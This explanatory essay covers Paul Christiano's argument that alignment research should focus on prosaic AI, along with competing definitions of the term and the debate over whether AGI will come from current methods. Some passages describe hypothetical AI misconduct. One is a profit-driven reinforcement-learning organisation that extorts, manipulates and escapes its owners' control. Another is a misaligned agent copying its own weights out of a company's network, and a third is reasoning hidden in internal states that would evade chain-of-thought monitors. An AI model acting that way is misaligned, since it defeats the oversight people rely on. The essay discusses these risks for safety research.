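# Why alignment research concentrates on prosaic AI

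## The argument and the ideas it relies on

Prosaic AI is advanced AI that developers could build by scaling up and combining existing machine-learning methods, with no fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. The term comes from Paul Christiano, a computer scientist then at the University of California, Berkeley. In his November 2016 online essay "Prosaic AI alignment", he argued that prosaic AI should probably be the largest focus of research on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems try to do what their developers or users want. He restated the case in 2018, by then a researcher at the AI company OpenAI, in *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, a podcast interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

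### Alignment and general intelligence

In that interview Christiano described alignment as the task of producing machines "trying to do the thing that we want them to do". This definition depends on a system's aims rather than its capability, so a system that aims at the right thing but often fails still counts as aligned. AI safety is a wider field that covers everything that might go badly with AI and includes political as well as technical remedies.

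The problem is hard even though developers write the code and choose the training. Christiano explained that some goals are much easier to train for than others. Developers can train a system to raise profits, draw visits to a website, or get users to press a button rating its work as good. They have no comparable way to train it to help a government find good policies or help people work out what they want. If machines come to make most decisions, the world will drift towards the goals that were easy to train for.

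Competition makes this worse. A company or state that puts alignment ahead of performance may fall behind one that does not, and Christiano called competitive pressure, "in some sense", the only reason there is a problem. A method that produced aligned but weak systems would therefore not help much. *Scalable AI control*, a set of slides from January 2017 (Christiano, 2017), accordingly takes whatever AI system works as the benchmark and sets the goal of building an aligned counterpart that is nearly as efficient and remains so as the underlying techniques improve. Christiano added that this is a different problem for each possible AI. Anyone who wants to start before advanced AI exists therefore has to choose which possible AI to work on, and the argument about prosaic AI concerns that choice.

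Alignment researchers worry most about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* credits the researcher Ben Goertzel with popularising the phrase in 2007, at the suggestion of Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind. Goertzel contrasted AGI with "narrow" AI, such as a chess program, which shows intelligence only within its own domain. Prosaic AGI is AGI that developers build with known methods.

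### How training works

The known methods are mainly those of deep learning, the training of large neural networks. In the interview, Christiano summarized them as defining an objective and a very broad class of models, then searching that class for a model that scores well on the objective.

A toy case contains the whole recipe. Suppose a taxi firm charges $3 for a one-mile ride and $5 for a two-mile ride, and a program has to learn to predict fares from distances. The programmer decides that a prediction will always have the form

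fare = *w* × distance + *b*

where *w* and *b* are numbers that the program may adjust. Every choice of *w* and *b* gives a different straight line, and the set of all those lines is the **model class**.

The program also needs a way to measure how well a line fits. Middlebury College's *ML1*, a course notebook that fits a line in just this way, uses the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared gaps between the predictions and the true values. If the program starts with *w* and *b* both at zero, it predicts $0 for each ride. The gaps are 3 and 5, and the error is (9 + 25) / 2 = 17. This measure is the **objective**. Engineers call it a loss because lower is better. With a minus sign in front, it becomes a score that training is meant to raise.

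The program searches for better values of *w* and *b* by **gradient descent**. It first calculates how fast the error changes as each number increases. At the starting point the rates are −13 for *w* and −8 for *b*, so raising either number reduces the error, and raising *w* reduces it faster. Together, these two rates form the gradient. Konkuk University's *Linear Regression via Gradient Descent* gives the rule for the next step, which is to subtract from each number its own rate multiplied by a small constant, the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1, *w* becomes 1.3 and *b* becomes 0.8, and the error drops from 17 to about 1.7. One more step brings it to about 0.17. After many more, the program settles close to *w* = 2 and *b* = 1, which is the firm's tariff of a dollar to start and two dollars a mile, even though the programmer never entered that tariff.

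A neural network is a much larger model class, with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, instead of two. The LibreTexts chapter *Learning with gradient descent* uses the example of reading handwritten digits. The network receives an image and produces ten numbers, one for each digit. For a picture of a 6, the desired output is a one in the position for 6 and zeros everywhere else. The objective is again the average squared distance between the network's output and the desired output. Gradient descent works the same way as before, although, as Konkuk University points out, no formula gives the best weights directly.

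Unlike the line's *w*, which anyone can read as a price per mile, the weights of a large network come with no labels for what they represent. The network's engineers chose the model class and the objective, and the search found the weights.

The objective is easy to specify for recognizing digits, because people can label the pictures. In reinforcement learning, the system acts and receives a reward for the outcome, and training adjusts the weights to make actions that led to more reward more likely. This works well for games, because a program can check who won. Nobody knows how to write a program that checks whether a system has acted as its owners would want, which makes alignment hard.

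### The field in November 2016

At the time, deep learning was doing especially well at games. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, did not yet exist. Christiano therefore expected that a superhuman prosaic AGI would most likely come from reinforcement learning.

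Very few people worked on alignment in 2016. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) put spending that year at perhaps $6.6 million, up from $1.75 million two years before. The largest research group, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was a non-profit in Berkeley with seven research fellows and accounted for about a quarter of the money. DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, most of whom had joined at the very end of the year, and OpenAI and Google Brain had around one. The company figures are rough guesses from conversations, and the count leaves out computer scientists who did relevant work for other reasons, but the order of magnitude is clear enough. MIRI's technical agenda, which AI Impacts described as placing little emphasis on deep learning in 2014, was still the largest coherent research project in the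 field.

That was beginning to change. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* lists for 2016 the paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the opening of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy's decision to make AI safety a focus area. Still, Christiano was asking for a shift of attention when he proposed that prosaic AI should be the largest focus, because most of the field was not yet working on it.

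Christiano argued against two reasons for doing little for now. Some people thought the problem could wait because the technology's builders would see how to make it safe once it existed. Others thought useful work was impossible until researchers knew more about what powerful AI would look like. He replied that if prosaic AGI is plausible, researchers may already know roughly what it will look like. If they study it now and find they can do nothing, that is bad news about the future too, because by assumption no great insight will come with the technology.

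### What Christiano feared

His example was an autonomous organisation run by a reinforcement-learning system that is rewarded for the organisation's profit. With powerful enough learning, it might outcompete human firms at making and selling goods, and also at influencing government policy and extorting and manipulating anyone in its way. As long as such organisations are weak enough for laws and institutions to govern them, they probably benefit people. Shareholders can take the gains while they control the hardware and the reward signal. But as AI improves, the organisations become far more powerful than their owners or the police, and the owners have no ready way to make them pursue anything but a quantity that is easy to calculate.

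People could respond by handicapping their AI systems, or by refusing to let them act alone. Christiano thought this would be precarious, because those who restrained their systems less would gain an economic advantage. If the systems were powerful, a few defectors could quickly overtake an honest majority. He compared this to the situation nuclear weapons created, and guessed that humanity would probably come through it, but at a risk he considered unreasonably high.

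He did not think that building prosaic AGI would supply the missing knowledge. Its builders would learn which of the known approaches works, fill in many details and gain a system to experiment on, and alignment researchers might then work several times faster. But if they had no idea how to proceed before, they would still have none. He argued that a programmer in 2016 could already write code for prosaic AGI that might reach superhuman performance, given enough computing power and a great deal of tuning, whereas nobody could write code for the alignment proposals of the day.

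### The three reasons

In the 2018 interview Christiano called prosaic AI a "motivating goal for research" and gave three reasons for adopting it.

1. Prosaic AI is a concrete model of what advanced AI might look like. Researchers can work on it directly, where otherwise they would be in the dark and would have to speculate about how the field may change.
2. Even if advanced AI turns out to need many more techniques, gradient descent over rich model classes will quite likely be among them. Developers who cannot use that technique safely will probably have a hard time whatever else they add.
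3. Existing techniques may go further than people guess. In that case AGI would catch people somewhat by surprise and leave little time for further work, so preparation made beforehand matters more.

He concluded from these that, as a general policy, researchers should learn to safely use the techniques they currently understand, then move on to techniques that might appear later. Ideally they would end up with a safe version of each technique that is about as useful as the original. This applies the idea of the aligned counterpart described in his slides to one ingredient at a time.

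The 2016 essay groups the same reasons differently. Its section on priorities has three headings: "Easy to start now", "Importance" and "Feasibility". The claim that researchers can start work immediately falls under "Easy to start now", where Christiano held that the problem is nearly as tractable today as it would be if prosaic AGI already existed, because alignment proposals depend little on details that are still unknown. "Importance" covers the value of a concrete model, shared techniques and the possibility that AGI arrives early. There he also argued that prosaic AGI is reasonably likely, with a chance above one in ten, and guessed that an hour of alignment work is worth perhaps ten times more if AGI comes soon.

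Christiano used "Feasibility" to answer an objection, so it has no counterpart among the three reasons. Researchers at MIRI in particular believed that nobody would manage to align prosaic AGI, and that safety required a much deeper understanding of intelligence. He replied that no one had an argument strong enough to justify confidence in that view. He added that if the task is impossible, the world needs to know, because it would then have to rely on coordination between AI developers to avoid a catastrophe. The same objection came up in the interview, where he distinguished people who doubt that existing techniques will go far from people who think they might but consider aligning them doomed.

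### The argument in steps

Put together, the essay and the interview yield six premises and a conclusion.

1. Known methods may be enough to produce AGI.
2. If someone built such a system today, nobody would know how to align it.
3. Building it would not by itself teach anyone how.
4. Work on aligning it can start now.
5. That work will be useful even if AGI turns out to need other methods.
6. The work counts for most if AGI comes early, and an early AGI is more likely to be a prosaic one.
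7. Therefore prosaic AGI should be the largest focus of current alignment research.

Premise 3 is directed at people who would rather wait, and premise 4 at those who think nothing can be done yet. Premise 5 covers the possibility that known methods turn out not to be enough. Premise 6 explains why a scenario can deserve more attention than its probability alone would suggest. To get from these premises to the conclusion, one must also assume that researchers should divide their effort according to how much good it can be expected to do, which depends on how likely a scenario is, how much is at stake in it, and how much today's work can help. Christiano did not state this assumption separately.

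The conclusion is about what share of alignment research should go to prosaic AI. The largest focus of a field may take up well under half of it if the rest is split among several others, and the premises don't require everyone to work on prosaic AI. Christiano also qualified the claim with "probably", and ended the essay by saying only that the arguments motivated him, for now, to work on prosaic AGI himself. He listed the essay under its earlier title, "Prosaic AI control", in a forum roundup called *my recent posts*, where he summarised it as claiming that research should first consider the case in which AI involves no "unknown unknowns".

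## Which systems count as prosaic AI

The strength of the six premises depends on which systems count as prosaic AI. If the term covers almost any machine that learns, AGI will very probably be prosaic, but researchers then know little about the systems they are preparing for. A definition limited to large neural networks much like today's describes systems they know a great deal about, but AGI may turn out to be something else. Christiano drew the boundary one way in 2016 and another in 2018, and Google DeepMind has since drawn it differently again.

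### Three definitions

The 2016 essay describes prosaic AGI as a system that can reproduce human behaviour without "qualitatively new ideas" about how intelligence works, and whose development turns up no "unknown unknowns", meaning questions nobody has thought to ask. Researchers in 2016 did not know which network design would work best, but they knew that the question was open, so a system that merely settles it is still prosaic. Prosaic systems can also be powerful, and the essay is largely about ones that outperform people.

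Under this definition, whether a system is prosaic depends on what people know, not on what the machine is like. If two laboratories build the same program, one through years of tuning and the other by deriving the design from a new theory of thought, only the tuned program is prosaic by the essay's wording. The definition also needs a date, because an idea can only be new relative to some year.

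In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Christiano gave a more practical test for how far an architecture can change before a system no longer counts as prosaic. He said alignment researchers have to assume something about what AI developers will give them, and suggested they assume a black box that takes inputs and produces outputs. Someone specifies how good the outputs were, and the box adjusts over time to do better. As in the taxi example, the box contains a model class, an objective and a search, but the alignment researcher doesn't need to know which model class it is, or whether developers chose the architecture themselves or had a program search for it. A new system is still prosaic as long as alignment methods built for the box apply to it, even if it would look strange to a machine-learning researcher of 2018.

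He was less definite about the objective. He said its form may matter, and he left open whether it has to supply gradients. The error in the taxi example supplied them, but a program that learns only whether it won a game has to estimate them from many attempts. The test also doesn't determine what the box ends up trying to do. Training selects for outputs that score well, and a system may produce them while pursuing the score, what its developers wanted, or something else that happened to correlate with both.

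Google DeepMind's definition goes by technical ingredients. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, define the "current paradigm" as the set of approaches that build on three ideas:

- scaling up computation and data;
- learning and search, as the means of turning computation and data into capability;
- algorithmic innovations that make learning and search more efficient.

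Their examples are large language models and game-playing systems like AlphaGo, which combine a trained network with a search through possible moves. They also include the tools that a model can call and its scaffolding, the ordinary code that turns the model into an agent by passing its output to those tools and feeding the results back. They assume that this paradigm will dominate for the foreseeable future, and they plan for it partly because nobody can design safeguards without some picture of how AI will develop. Their safety plan covers only part of the paradigm, the capabilities that foundation models acquire through gradient descent. Foundation models are large networks that developers train on broad data and adapt to many uses.

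### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who say that alignment research should concentrate on prosaic AI may have any of these claims in mind:

- AGI may descend from current machine learning.
- Studying current machine learning helps researchers understand how to align AGI.
- Developers can align prosaic AGI.

In 2016, MIRI added a machine-learning agenda to its theoretical research. "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems" (Taylor 2016) set out eight topics that looked tractable at the time, including how to train a system to imitate people robustly and what kind of objective would discourage a system from causing large side effects. People at MIRI did not see the agenda as a bet on prosaic AGI, though it could look like one from outside. They meant it for scenarios in which advanced AI arrives fairly soon and descends fairly directly from the machine learning of the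 day, but they still expected that aligning such AI would take deep new insights into intelligence. They accepted that studying machine learning would help, but not that anyone could align prosaic AGI.

Christiano likewise told Wiblin that he and MIRI probably disagreed somewhat about whether current methods could produce general intelligence, but much more sharply about whether anyone could make the resulting systems safe. The six premises of his own argument do not include the claim that developers can align prosaic AGI.

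Descending from current machine learning is also a weaker condition than being prosaic in the sense of the 2016 essay. A future system that kept gradient descent but added a discovery about reasoning that nobody has made yet would meet only the first condition.

Researchers can do experimental safety work because they think studying machine learning helps, without having an opinion on whether AGI will be prosaic. *What just happened?*, a retrospective on the field, counts the 2016 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" as an early step in the field's shift towards a more pragmatic and empirical approach. That paper justified studying practical problems in modern systems on the grounds that the work would probably be useful against many risks, near and distant. The number of researchers who experiment on language models is therefore a poor measure of how many accept Christiano's argument.

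### Hard cases

The definitions give the following verdicts on six kinds of system, some of which developers have already built.

| Case | 2016 essay | Black-box test | DeepMind's current paradigm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Prosaic | Prosaic | Included |
| Text pretraining, then reinforcement learning | No new idea, but a surprise | Prosaic | Included by name |
| Tool-using agents | Prosaic | Clear for the model, unclear for the code around it | Included by name |
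| Reasoning in internal states | Probably prosaic | Depends on the alignment method | Probably included |
| Brain-inspired learner | Depends on whether it needs a discovery about the brain | Prosaic on a literal reading | Probably included, but outside much of the safety plan |
| Method that AI systems discover | Depends on the idea | Prosaic if the result still learns from a score | Included if it makes learning or search more efficient |

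**The transformer** is the network design behind most large language models. Researchers at Google published it in June 2017, seven months after Christiano's essay. In these language models, the calculation for each word draws on the words before it, using a mechanism called attention to determine how much each earlier word counts. During training, the network can do this for all the words in a passage at once, which makes it practical to train on enormous amounts of text. The transformer is a better way of moving information around a network, and it is hard to describe as a new idea about the nature of intelligence. The essay had also listed model architecture among the details on which alignment proposals depend only weakly. By 2018, Christiano was mentioning attention when he described the model classes he had in mind.

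**Text pretraining** is harder to classify using the essay's description. Next-word prediction was already an old exercise in 2016, so nobody needed a new idea to try it, but the amount of general ability it produced at scale was a surprise. Pretraining therefore fits one of the essay's two phrases better than the other, since an old method can still answer a question that few people had thought to ask. It fits the black-box test easily. During pretraining, the model is adjusted to improve a score based on the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. Developers later switch to a reward for good answers and continue adjusting the model.

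**Tool-using agents** are harder to classify because it is unclear how much of the agent counts as the trained system. A language model that can run programs and browse the web consists of a trained network and a good deal of handwritten code. If developers train the network while it works inside that code, the training score reflects the performance of the whole agent. If they add the code later, part of the agent's behaviour comes from code that played no part in training.

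Shah and colleagues avoid the problem by including tools and scaffolding in their definition, and they expect the same general approach to safety to work for chatbots and agents. They acknowledge that agents bring new risks. For example, a misaligned system could copy its own weights out of a company's computers more easily if it had tools for scanning networks, so access controls matter more for agents than for chatbots. They also note that part of their plan against misuse would fail if dangerous capabilities came from the interaction of several components that were each easy to reproduce, because a bad actor could rebuild any safeguarded component without its safeguards.

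**Reasoning in internal states** would replace the chain of thought, the text in which many current models work through a problem before they answer. The model would keep its intermediate steps as numbers inside the network rather than as readable text. It would still take inputs, produce outputs and learn from a score, so methods that judge only outputs would still apply, but methods that monitor written reasoning would not. The result of Christiano's test therefore depends on the alignment method. Describing the model as a black box obscures this, because some current methods depend on looking inside it.

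DeepMind's definition would probably admit such a model as an algorithmic innovation, even though the change might weaken assumptions behind the company's safety plan. Shah and colleagues point out that current architectures give up some capacity for long step-by-step reasoning so that training can run in parallel. They cite this as one reason to think that models will not soon reason so powerfully during use that they revise their basic concepts and, with them, their goals. They call this risk goal drift and leave it to future work. An architecture that removed the limit on reasoning could stay within the paradigm and still make goal drift a risk sooner.

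Definitions of prosaic AI disagree most clearly about brain-inspired designs. The online post *My AGI Threat Model* describes an agent with three learned parts. A world-model predicts what will happen, a value function judges how good that would be, and a planner uses both to choose actions. All three start from random weights and learn together in one extremely long run of reinforcement learning, until the agent has a common-sense understanding of the world. The post likens this process to how the brain works. It also assumes that the agent keeps learning after deployment, and calls this unavoidable.

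One commenter on *My AGI Threat Model* found continued learning implausible as a forecast but added that it "isn't terribly non-prosaic". That seems right under the black-box test, since Christiano's box "adjusts over time" and he set no point at which it has to stop. However, an alignment method that consists of checking a finished system before release would never have a finished system to check. Under the 2016 wording, whether the agent is prosaic depends on how its designers developed it. It is prosaic if they combined known kinds of reinforcement learning, but if they first had to discover how the brain learns, they relied on a fundamentally new idea about intelligence, and the agent is not prosaic even if it behaves exactly like the box.

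**Methods that AI systems discover** make it unclear whose knowledge counts when deciding whether a system is prosaic. Shah and colleagues expect AI systems to speed up AI research by doing the same sort of work as human researchers. If an AI system finds a better training algorithm this way, the classification of later systems hardly changes. If it finds something fundamentally new about intelligence, a system built on that discovery is no longer prosaic in the 2016 sense, though the system that made the discovery may have been. DeepMind's researchers do not expect AI systems to edit their own weights directly, and they leave the risks of that to later work. A system that rewrote itself without training against any score would also fail Christiano's test, because the alignment researcher would have nothing to adjust.

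### The 2016 picture and the systems of 2026

In the essay that defined prosaic AI, Christiano also bet on reinforcement learning, because he thought extending other methods beyond human performance would require new ideas. Games were the natural comparison at the time. A program that only imitates human players has no obvious way to become much better than they are, whereas one that plays for reward can find moves that no person has shown it.

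The leading systems of 2026 developed differently. They are language models, first pretrained only to predict text accurately, a stage the essay did not mention. Pretraining supplies most of their general knowledge and their command of language. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards, applied to a network that can already follow an instruction, explain a joke or write a program.

Christiano's essay was more accurate about how systems get past imitation. Developers now use reinforcement learning heavily to improve models at mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. The model tries a problem many times, and training strengthens whatever led to correct results, so it can learn solutions that no person wrote down. Christiano's reason for expecting reinforcement learning applies well to this stage. Judging by the essay, his mistake was to leave out what the reinforcement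 learning would start from.

That omission matters for the alignment problem he described. Unlike his profit-seeking organisation, a pretrained model has learned from a vast amount of writing about what people want, and developers can ask it in ordinary language to be helpful or honest. It may not try to be, but its starting point differs from that of an agent that begins with random weights and the goal of increasing a bank balance.

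The reward also no longer has to be a simple quantity such as profit, because developers now train on human judgements too. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions serve as the reward. Christiano described a similar idea in his 2018 interview with 80,000 Hours. He was discussing debate, a proposed method in which AI systems argue before a human judge, and said that developers would have to train models to approximate the judge because human judgements are so expensive. Training on predicted preferences narrows the gap between what people want and what is rewarded, but doesn't close it, because a system can still raise its predicted score without doing what people want.

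Since about 2015, he had expected agents built from language models to work well. In 2023, he thought his biggest mistake had been to overrate the importance of splitting a task into pieces, when models did well by working through everything in a single chain of thought.

### What the category rules out

The definitions held up through these changes much better than the forecast did, but they might hold up through any change. If "known methods" means whatever methods are known at the time of speaking, each new success becomes prosaic as soon as people understand it, and the claim that AGI will use known methods can never turn out false.

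With a fixed date, the category excludes some systems. Expert systems, once a leading approach to AI, draw conclusions from large collections of facts and rules. If people write those rules by hand, there is no search and no score driving improvement, so the systems fail the black-box test. The kind of AI that MIRI hoped to make possible would also fail, because its designers would understand its way of thinking directly instead of leaving a training process to find one. Christiano guessed that someone in 1990 who had to write down a concrete way AGI might work could easily have given 10 to 20 per cent of their probability to the cluster he later called prosaic, which would leave at least 80 per cent for other approaches.

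*Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) defines a narrower category, which covers systems close to the language models of its day and excludes any with radically new elements. It excludes, for example, a transformer trained jointly with a large knowledge graph (a database of linked facts) and a system that replaces backpropagation, the procedure for calculating the gradient in a neural network, with a significantly different learning algorithm. Both could pass Christiano's test if the whole system still improved against a score. The paper concedes that borderline cases could stretch even this narrower category until it became meaningless, but reports none at the time.

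DeepMind's definition is easier to refute in one respect, because Shah and colleagues name the events that would prove their assumption wrong. Progress might stall before AI becomes capable of severe harm, or a new paradigm might displace the current one, in which case they would have to fundamentally rethink their approach. But a new paradigm would be hard to recognise, because their definition already includes algorithmic innovations that make learning and search more efficient, and a revolutionary learning algorithm could fit that description.

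The black-box test has a different weakness. If a system counts as prosaic only while the box's alignment methods apply to it, then those methods carry over to prosaic systems by definition. Which future systems will pass the test, and for which methods, is still an empirical question. Debate requires outputs that a person can judge, chain-of-thought monitoring requires readable reasoning, and testing before release requires a system that stays much the same afterwards. A new design can fail to meet one of these conditions and still meet the others.

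Christiano defined prosaic AI broadly because he wanted methods that would work whatever the remaining details turned out to be. The broad definition is misused when someone relies on it to show that prosaic AGI is likely, then switches to a narrow one to show that researchers already know what it will look like. For example, a researcher might give a 90 per cent chance to AGI that learns from a score, then spend a year on a quirk of one chatbot. That estimate gives almost no information about whether the year was well spent, because most of the systems it covers may not share the quirk. Any estimate of how likely prosaic AGI is therefore needs a definition and a date, and it supports only research on systems that fit that definition.

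## How likely it is that AGI will be prosaic

In 2016, Christiano put the chance of prosaic AGI at more than 10 per cent, without claiming that it was the most likely outcome. He knew of no convincing argument that it was impossible, and he concluded from the previous thirty years that learning algorithms with plenty of computation and data can do surprisingly well against approaches that require someone to understand how to think.

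### The 1990 exercise

Christiano supported this with the thought experiment about a forecaster in 1990, who could have given a probability of 10 to 20 per cent to the methods that later worked. If the forecaster had also assumed that AGI would need no new ideas, Christiano thought the probability could have been 20 to 40 per cent. In the 2018 interview he said, more loosely, that these methods would have filled more than a tenth, and perhaps a third, of a researcher's field of view in 1990, because the systems of 2018 closely resembled what people were imagining in the late 1980s. He added that judging this in hindsight is hazardous and that he would defer to people who had worked in the field at the time.

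The exercise suggests that a modest probability can be worth acting on. Alignment researchers who had taken that 10 per cent seriously in 1990 would have developed techniques that still applied decades later. But Christiano picked the cluster after it had succeeded, and hindsight can easily make a winner seem easier to spot than it was.

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's survey of AI experts, published in 2016 and posted online as *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), offers a partial check on Christiano's picture of neural networks as one serious candidate among several. Respondents could tick any number of research approaches that they thought might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. Cognitive science came top with 47.9 per cent, and 39.6 per cent ticked artificial neural networks, slightly fewer than ticked integrated cognitive architectures. These figures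 are shares of respondents, not probabilities, and the survey came long after 1990, but they fit Christiano's picture. About a third of respondents (32.5 per cent) also ticked methods that were still completely unknown. A major contribution from such methods would make AGI non-prosaic in the 2016 sense.

### The argument from evolution

In the interview, Wiblin asked for reasons to think that existing techniques could produce general intelligence. Christiano answered that evolution, a process much like them, already had. Evolution tried random genomes, kept the ones whose organisms reproduced best, varied them a little and repeated the process, all without any understanding of intelligence. Machine learning also searches a huge set of designs for those that score well, so with enough computation it should produce general intelligence too. This argument leaves open how much computation that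 would take.

His rough upper figure was 20 orders of magnitude (a factor of 10^20) more computation than the machine-learning experiments of 2018 used. It comes from counting the neurons in the brains of all the organisms that have ever lived. Shah and colleagues report that the computation used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year between 2010 and 2024. At that rate, growing by 20 orders of magnitude would take about 33 years, and the eight years since the interview would account for fewer than five of them. Developers are therefore far from being able to repeat evolution. If known methods produce AGI soon, it will be because gradient descent searches far more efficiently than evolution did.

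Even as a claim about unlimited computation, the argument has weak points, and Christiano went through several of them.

- **The environment.** Evolution had a whole planet to work with, and a simulation might be too simple to reward intelligence. Christiano replied that most of the interesting complexity came from other organisms, which a simulated evolution would produce anyway. The exact way materials break, for instance, hardly mattered until people began building technology, and by then they were already intelligent.
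- **The count.** Neurons may be the wrong thing to count if much of the useful computation happens inside cells or while an embryo develops. He doubted this, since brains spend a great deal of energy on sending signals over long distances, which would be wasteful if the real work happened elsewhere.
- **The architecture.** Engineers usually fix a network's design and adjust only its weights, whereas evolution also searched over designs. He replied that engineers can search over designs too, so this again comes down to cost.
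- **Luck.** People can only find themselves on a planet where intelligence evolved, so the fact that it evolved here is weak evidence that it evolves easily.

Christiano answered the point about luck with an argument from a paper by Carl Shulman and Bostrom. Octopuses are fairly intelligent, and the last ancestor they shared with humans was a simple worm. Intelligence therefore seems to have evolved twice on Earth, and any wildly improbable step must have come before that worm. A lucky step between octopus and human intelligence remains possible, but he found it hard to say where, because birds and mammals also became intelligent independently.

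Brute-force search also has difficulty with traits whose benefits take a lifetime to appear. To find out whether one form of curiosity serves people better than another, a search has to run whole lives and compare them. Christiano thought this might take too much computation if the traits are complicated, in which case someone would have to understand them first.

The argument makes it hard to claim that learning from a score can never produce general intelligence. It gives much less reason to think that this approach will produce it first, since a good theory of intelligence might let researchers build it with a tiny fraction of the computation.

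### DeepMind's case for the current paradigm

Shah and colleagues' assumption that the current paradigm will stay dominant is a nearer and more limited claim. To defend it against the two events that would refute it, a wall in progress and a new paradigm, they make six claims, three about each:

1. Past gains came mainly from more computation, more data and more efficient algorithms.
2. All three can plausibly keep growing at recent rates for five years.
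3. Their growth will continue to make AI meaningfully more capable.
4. The current paradigm has a head start in money and expertise over any rival.
5. While it keeps delivering, developers have less incentive to invest in alternatives.
6. No mature alternative shows comparable promise.

The first claim has the most evidence behind it. Besides the growth in computation, Shah and colleagues cite estimates that the computation a language model needs to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. For the second claim, they rely on a 2024 analysis by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues, which examined whether power, chips, data or the minimum time a network needs to process each batch would prevent a training run in 2030 from using 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4's. It concluded that none of them would.

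Data is the most disputed of the four. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, cites an estimate that developers will use up the stock of high-quality public text between 2026 and 2032. Language models drafted most of the review, and people checked it. Sevilla's more optimistic conclusion also counts images, video and other material. It is still unclear whether those, or text generated by models, can fully replace human writing.

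DeepMind's researchers are less sure of the third claim. They would find it surprising if scaling stopped working, but they don't rule it out. Both sides here appeal to the same scaling laws, which describe how a model's prediction error falls as computation grows. The usual form is

error = *a* × *C*<sup>−*b*</sup>

where *C* is the computation and *a* and *b* are constants. If *b* is 0.05, to take an illustrative value, ten times the computation cuts the error by about 11 per cent, and the next tenfold increase cuts what remains by 11 per cent again. Optimists point out that the curve has stayed smooth over several orders of magnitude. *Position* (2026), a paper that expects AGI to come from systems of cooperating agents, treats the shrinking gains as a bottleneck for any single model. The law supports both descriptions, and it doesn't say how low the error must be before a system is generally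 intelligent.

Claims four to six are about incentives. They make it likely that companies will keep trying current methods first, but they are little evidence of whether those methods will be enough. Even these incentives may weaken, since Shah and colleagues note that a cheaper paradigm becomes more attractive as training runs become more expensive. Their sixth claim is also easier to defend than it looks, because the alternatives they name are systems that hardly learn at all and emulations of human brains, and today's leading critics of language models propose nothing close to either.

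If progress hit a wall, much of the research in their safety plan would become less relevant, but so would the dangers it addresses, and they describe this as a relatively graceful failure. A new paradigm, by contrast, would make many of their plans inappropriate. Showing only that current methods will stall therefore does little to weaken the case for preparing for AGI built with them. A critic also has to argue that other methods will produce AGI, and soon enough that preparing for those would have been a better use of researchers' time.

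### What the sceptics dispute

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks other methods will be needed. According to Sarma and colleagues, he argues that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence by predicting one word after another, because they lack a model of the world, contact with it through the senses, and the ability to plan. Alliancy (2026) reported in September, in *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*, that he still rejected language models as a viable path. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, goes further and doubts deep learning as a whole.

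The objection is most persuasive when it concerns how a system learns rather than what it currently gets wrong, since the next model may fix those errors. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) makes the argument about learning in a chapter of its report on the future of AI research. It argues that text leaves out the everyday knowledge writers assume their readers have, and that only watching the world, even on video, does not teach someone how to act in it. An agent that acts can test what causes what. On this view, more text may improve a model in many ways without ever supplying what is missing.

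The engineer Ali Minai would add other requirements. In *Position Paper* (2025), he argues that even a robot waiter would be worse than useless without abilities such as motivating itself, revising its plans as it goes, and learning throughout its working life. He takes animals as the model of general intelligence, and in animals these abilities depend on drives, memory and a body that developed together. According to The Decoder, the AAAI panel found some of the same gaps in the systems of early 2025: they struggled with long-term planning, could not learn continuously and had no structured memory of past events.

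Many people in the field seem to share these doubts. AAAI also surveyed 475 people, about two-thirds of them academics, and 76 per cent of those who answered the relevant question thought that scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. TechSpot reported this as the view of 76 per cent of all 475, but the number was probably smaller, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions on, and only 31 per cent answered those on AI with a physical body. TechSpot also quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a contributor to the report, who criticised the vast investments in scaling because there was no comparable effort to understand how the systems work.

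The three-quarters of AI researchers who call scaling alone unlikely to work do not necessarily reject prosaic AGI. Someone who expects AGI to come from a language model combined with known techniques for memory and planning would give the same answer. According to The Decoder, over 60 per cent of respondents expected symbolic methods, which manipulate explicit facts and rules, to make up a large part of a system that reasons like a person. Those methods are older than deep learning, so combining the two does not necessarily require a new idea about intelligence, though it may well do so.

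The alternatives that critics propose often fit the broader definitions of prosaic AI too. LeCun's design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, learns to predict abstract descriptions of what it observes rather than the next word. It would be a major change for the industry, but it is still a neural network that improves against a training objective, so it passes the black-box test. AAAI's chapter on embodied AI reports that robotics researchers are newly emphasizing reinforcement learning over very large numbers of trials, and it sees no intrinsic obstacle to human-level agents with bodies. *Position* doubts single models but proposes systems of agents, which DeepMind counts as part of the current paradigm. The lifelong learning that Minai demands would be a bigger threat to prosaic alignment, because it would undermine any safety method that relies on checking a finished system.

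### When AGI arrives and which methods produce it

People arguing about AGI often confuse when it will arrive with how it will be built. LeCun said in 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", with a long tail of later possibilities. Someone who expects scaling to succeed slowly could give the same estimate. Some of the people Sarma and colleagues call economic skeptics think highly capable AI may arrive soon, and doubt only that it will quickly transform the economy. Their disagreement with the optimists does not change how likely AGI is to be prosaic.

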